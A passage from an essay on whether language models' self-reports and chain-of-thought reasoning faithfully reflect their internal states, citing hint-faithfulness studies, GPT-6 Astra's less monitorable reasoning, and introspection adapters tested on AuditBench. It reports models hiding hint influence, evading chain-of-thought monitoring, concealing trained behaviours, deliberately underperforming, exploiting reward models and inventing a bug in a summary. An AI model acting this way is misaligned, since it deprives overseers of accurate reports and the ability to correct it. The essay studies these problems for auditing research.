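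The word search is also a crude measure. Words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" appear in ordinary reasoning, and a model can mention the professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion determined its answer. The model might also have given some of the same wrong answers without a hint. Young found elsewhere that the choice of classifier can change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points, so small differences between studies mean little.

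A model's account of its steps may be more reliable than its account of outside influences. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed Claude's reportable patterns, its performance on grade-school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. The written steps apparently helped it reach its answers, so leaving them out would have lowered its performance. A model can, however, follow a professor's hint without mentioning it.

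To find out whether narrowing affects faithfulness, researchers would have to measure both in the same models. The Olmo models would suit this, because Young's 12 models included Olmo 3 7B Think, which lost most of its variety at SFT. If narrowing makes reasoning unfaithful, the model's rate of acknowledging hints should also drop most at SFT. A larger drop at another stage would suggest another cause. The base model would need examples in its prompt to produce comparable reasoning.

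### GPT-6 Astra

A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor for reasons with no obvious link to mode collapse. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information.

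Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of reasoning concealed in seemingly unrelated text. It also reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still considers the trend serious and wants auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

Greater control over the reasoning text is not narrowing, because a model that can change what it writes when told to has more ways of writing its reasoning. Astra may also differ from Sol in its architecture. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. The safety experts in the article were less worried about Astra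 itself than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning steps become completely opaque. Because the two models may differ in so many ways, nobody can attribute the change in monitorability to narrowing.

### Answers that never change

The argument's fourth step is that a self-report is an output, so tuning can narrow it like any other. This can certainly make a report useless. If $S$ is the state that a report is supposed to describe and $R$ is the report, the information that the report carries about the state is

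$$I(S;R) = H(R) - H(R\mid S)$$

Here $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reports, and $H(R\mid S)$ is the entropy that remains once the state is known. The second term cannot be negative, so the reports never carry more information about the state than their entropy. In the table, a hint sways a model's answer half the time, and the user asks each time whether it did.

| How the model replies | Entropy of replies | Information about the hint |
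|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| "Yes" or "no" at random | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Correctly 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

A reply that is fixed or varies at random gives the user no information about the model's state. Tuning makes replies more informative if it removes variation unrelated to that state. This seems to have happened with injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The tuned version's replies had less entropy than the base version's (0.70 bits against 0.98) but carried about 0.22 bits of information about the injection, while the base version's carried almost none.

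In *Is Knowledge Both Capability and Alignment?*, the blogger lukstafi published an essay by Claude Opus 4.7 that presents the views of janus and Antra, two close observers of language models. Both object to Anthropic training Claude to express particular attitudes towards its own situation, such as curiosity instead of anxiety. The essay reports that Antra found the same approved attitudes in eight out of eight samples from Opus 4.7. If training makes a model give this answer whatever is going on inside it, users can't learn about its internal state by asking. They would probably believe the answer anyway, because it is always the same.

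Eight matching replies are not enough to show that this has happened, because a model whose state never changed would also give the same reply every time. A researcher would have to change the state and see whether the reply changes. The essay also adds no independent evidence, because it is a second-hand account of the critics' views written by the model whose training they criticise.

An experiment described in the essay provides better support. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on replies that wander off the subject, continue with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then return to the question. The model then interrupted itself more often, but its corrections were no more successful than before. Training on approved descriptions of a model's feelings or reasons could likewise teach it the wording without making its reports more accurate.

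However, training a model to describe itself in a certain way can make the description more accurate. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with relevant ethical considerations. They tested it without asking for reflection. In one test, the model summarised work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real.

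After this training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often on the model's list before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these words, the score rose again to 0.22. The training taught Haiku to write about honesty when asked to reflect, and Haiku then drew on the same concepts without being asked to reflect. The fact that training produced a self-description therefore doesn't show whether the description is true.

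### Why a narrower model might describe itself better

A model that behaves consistently is easier to describe. If it always recommends the cheapest option, one sentence can describe that habit, whereas a base model that imitates thousands of writers has no single habit to report. Tuned models also predict their own text unusually well. This helps with questions about what a model will do, but a model can predict that it will say "heads" without being able to identify the cause.

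Researchers can also train models to report their habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a tuned model, each with a known behaviour such as playing down fire risks. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour. The adapter learned first from correct descriptions and then, through DPO, from pairs that favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

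The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were also trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time when the agent could use the adapter, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. Another test used a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases of reward models. Over 100 questions, it revealed 16 of these biases with the adapter and 2 without it.

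The adapter's training had not included any of these models, so the details in their reports must have come largely from the models themselves. This information was missing from their ordinary replies, which supports the critics of stock answers. But the adapter was also produced by tuning, and it also pushes replies towards one kind of statement. Tuning can therefore hide information about a model or bring it out, depending on which reports it rewards.

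The reports are unreliable. With a later version of the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests said roughly that in 33.0 per cent of their replies, while models with other hidden behaviours made the same claim in 15.8 per cent of theirs. If half of all models underperformed deliberately and every model gave the same number of replies, only about two in three such claims would be true. The model that exploited reward models also never said that its many habits were aimed at getting high scores from those models.

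The adapter worked less well on behaviours that a model had before adapter training began. Models described two such behaviours in 8 to 10 per cent of replies, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards. This matters for ordinary assistants because their habits come mostly from post-training, long before anyone would train an adapter for them.

These reports also describe general habits, not the reasons for a particular answer. A model might correctly report that it tends to agree with professors and still be unable to identify whether a professor's opinion decided its last answer. Researchers could test for this ability by training a model to report the influence of some kinds of hint and then testing it on other kinds. They would need to include questions that the model answers the same way without the hint, because a model that had only learned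 to report every hint as an influence would get those wrong.
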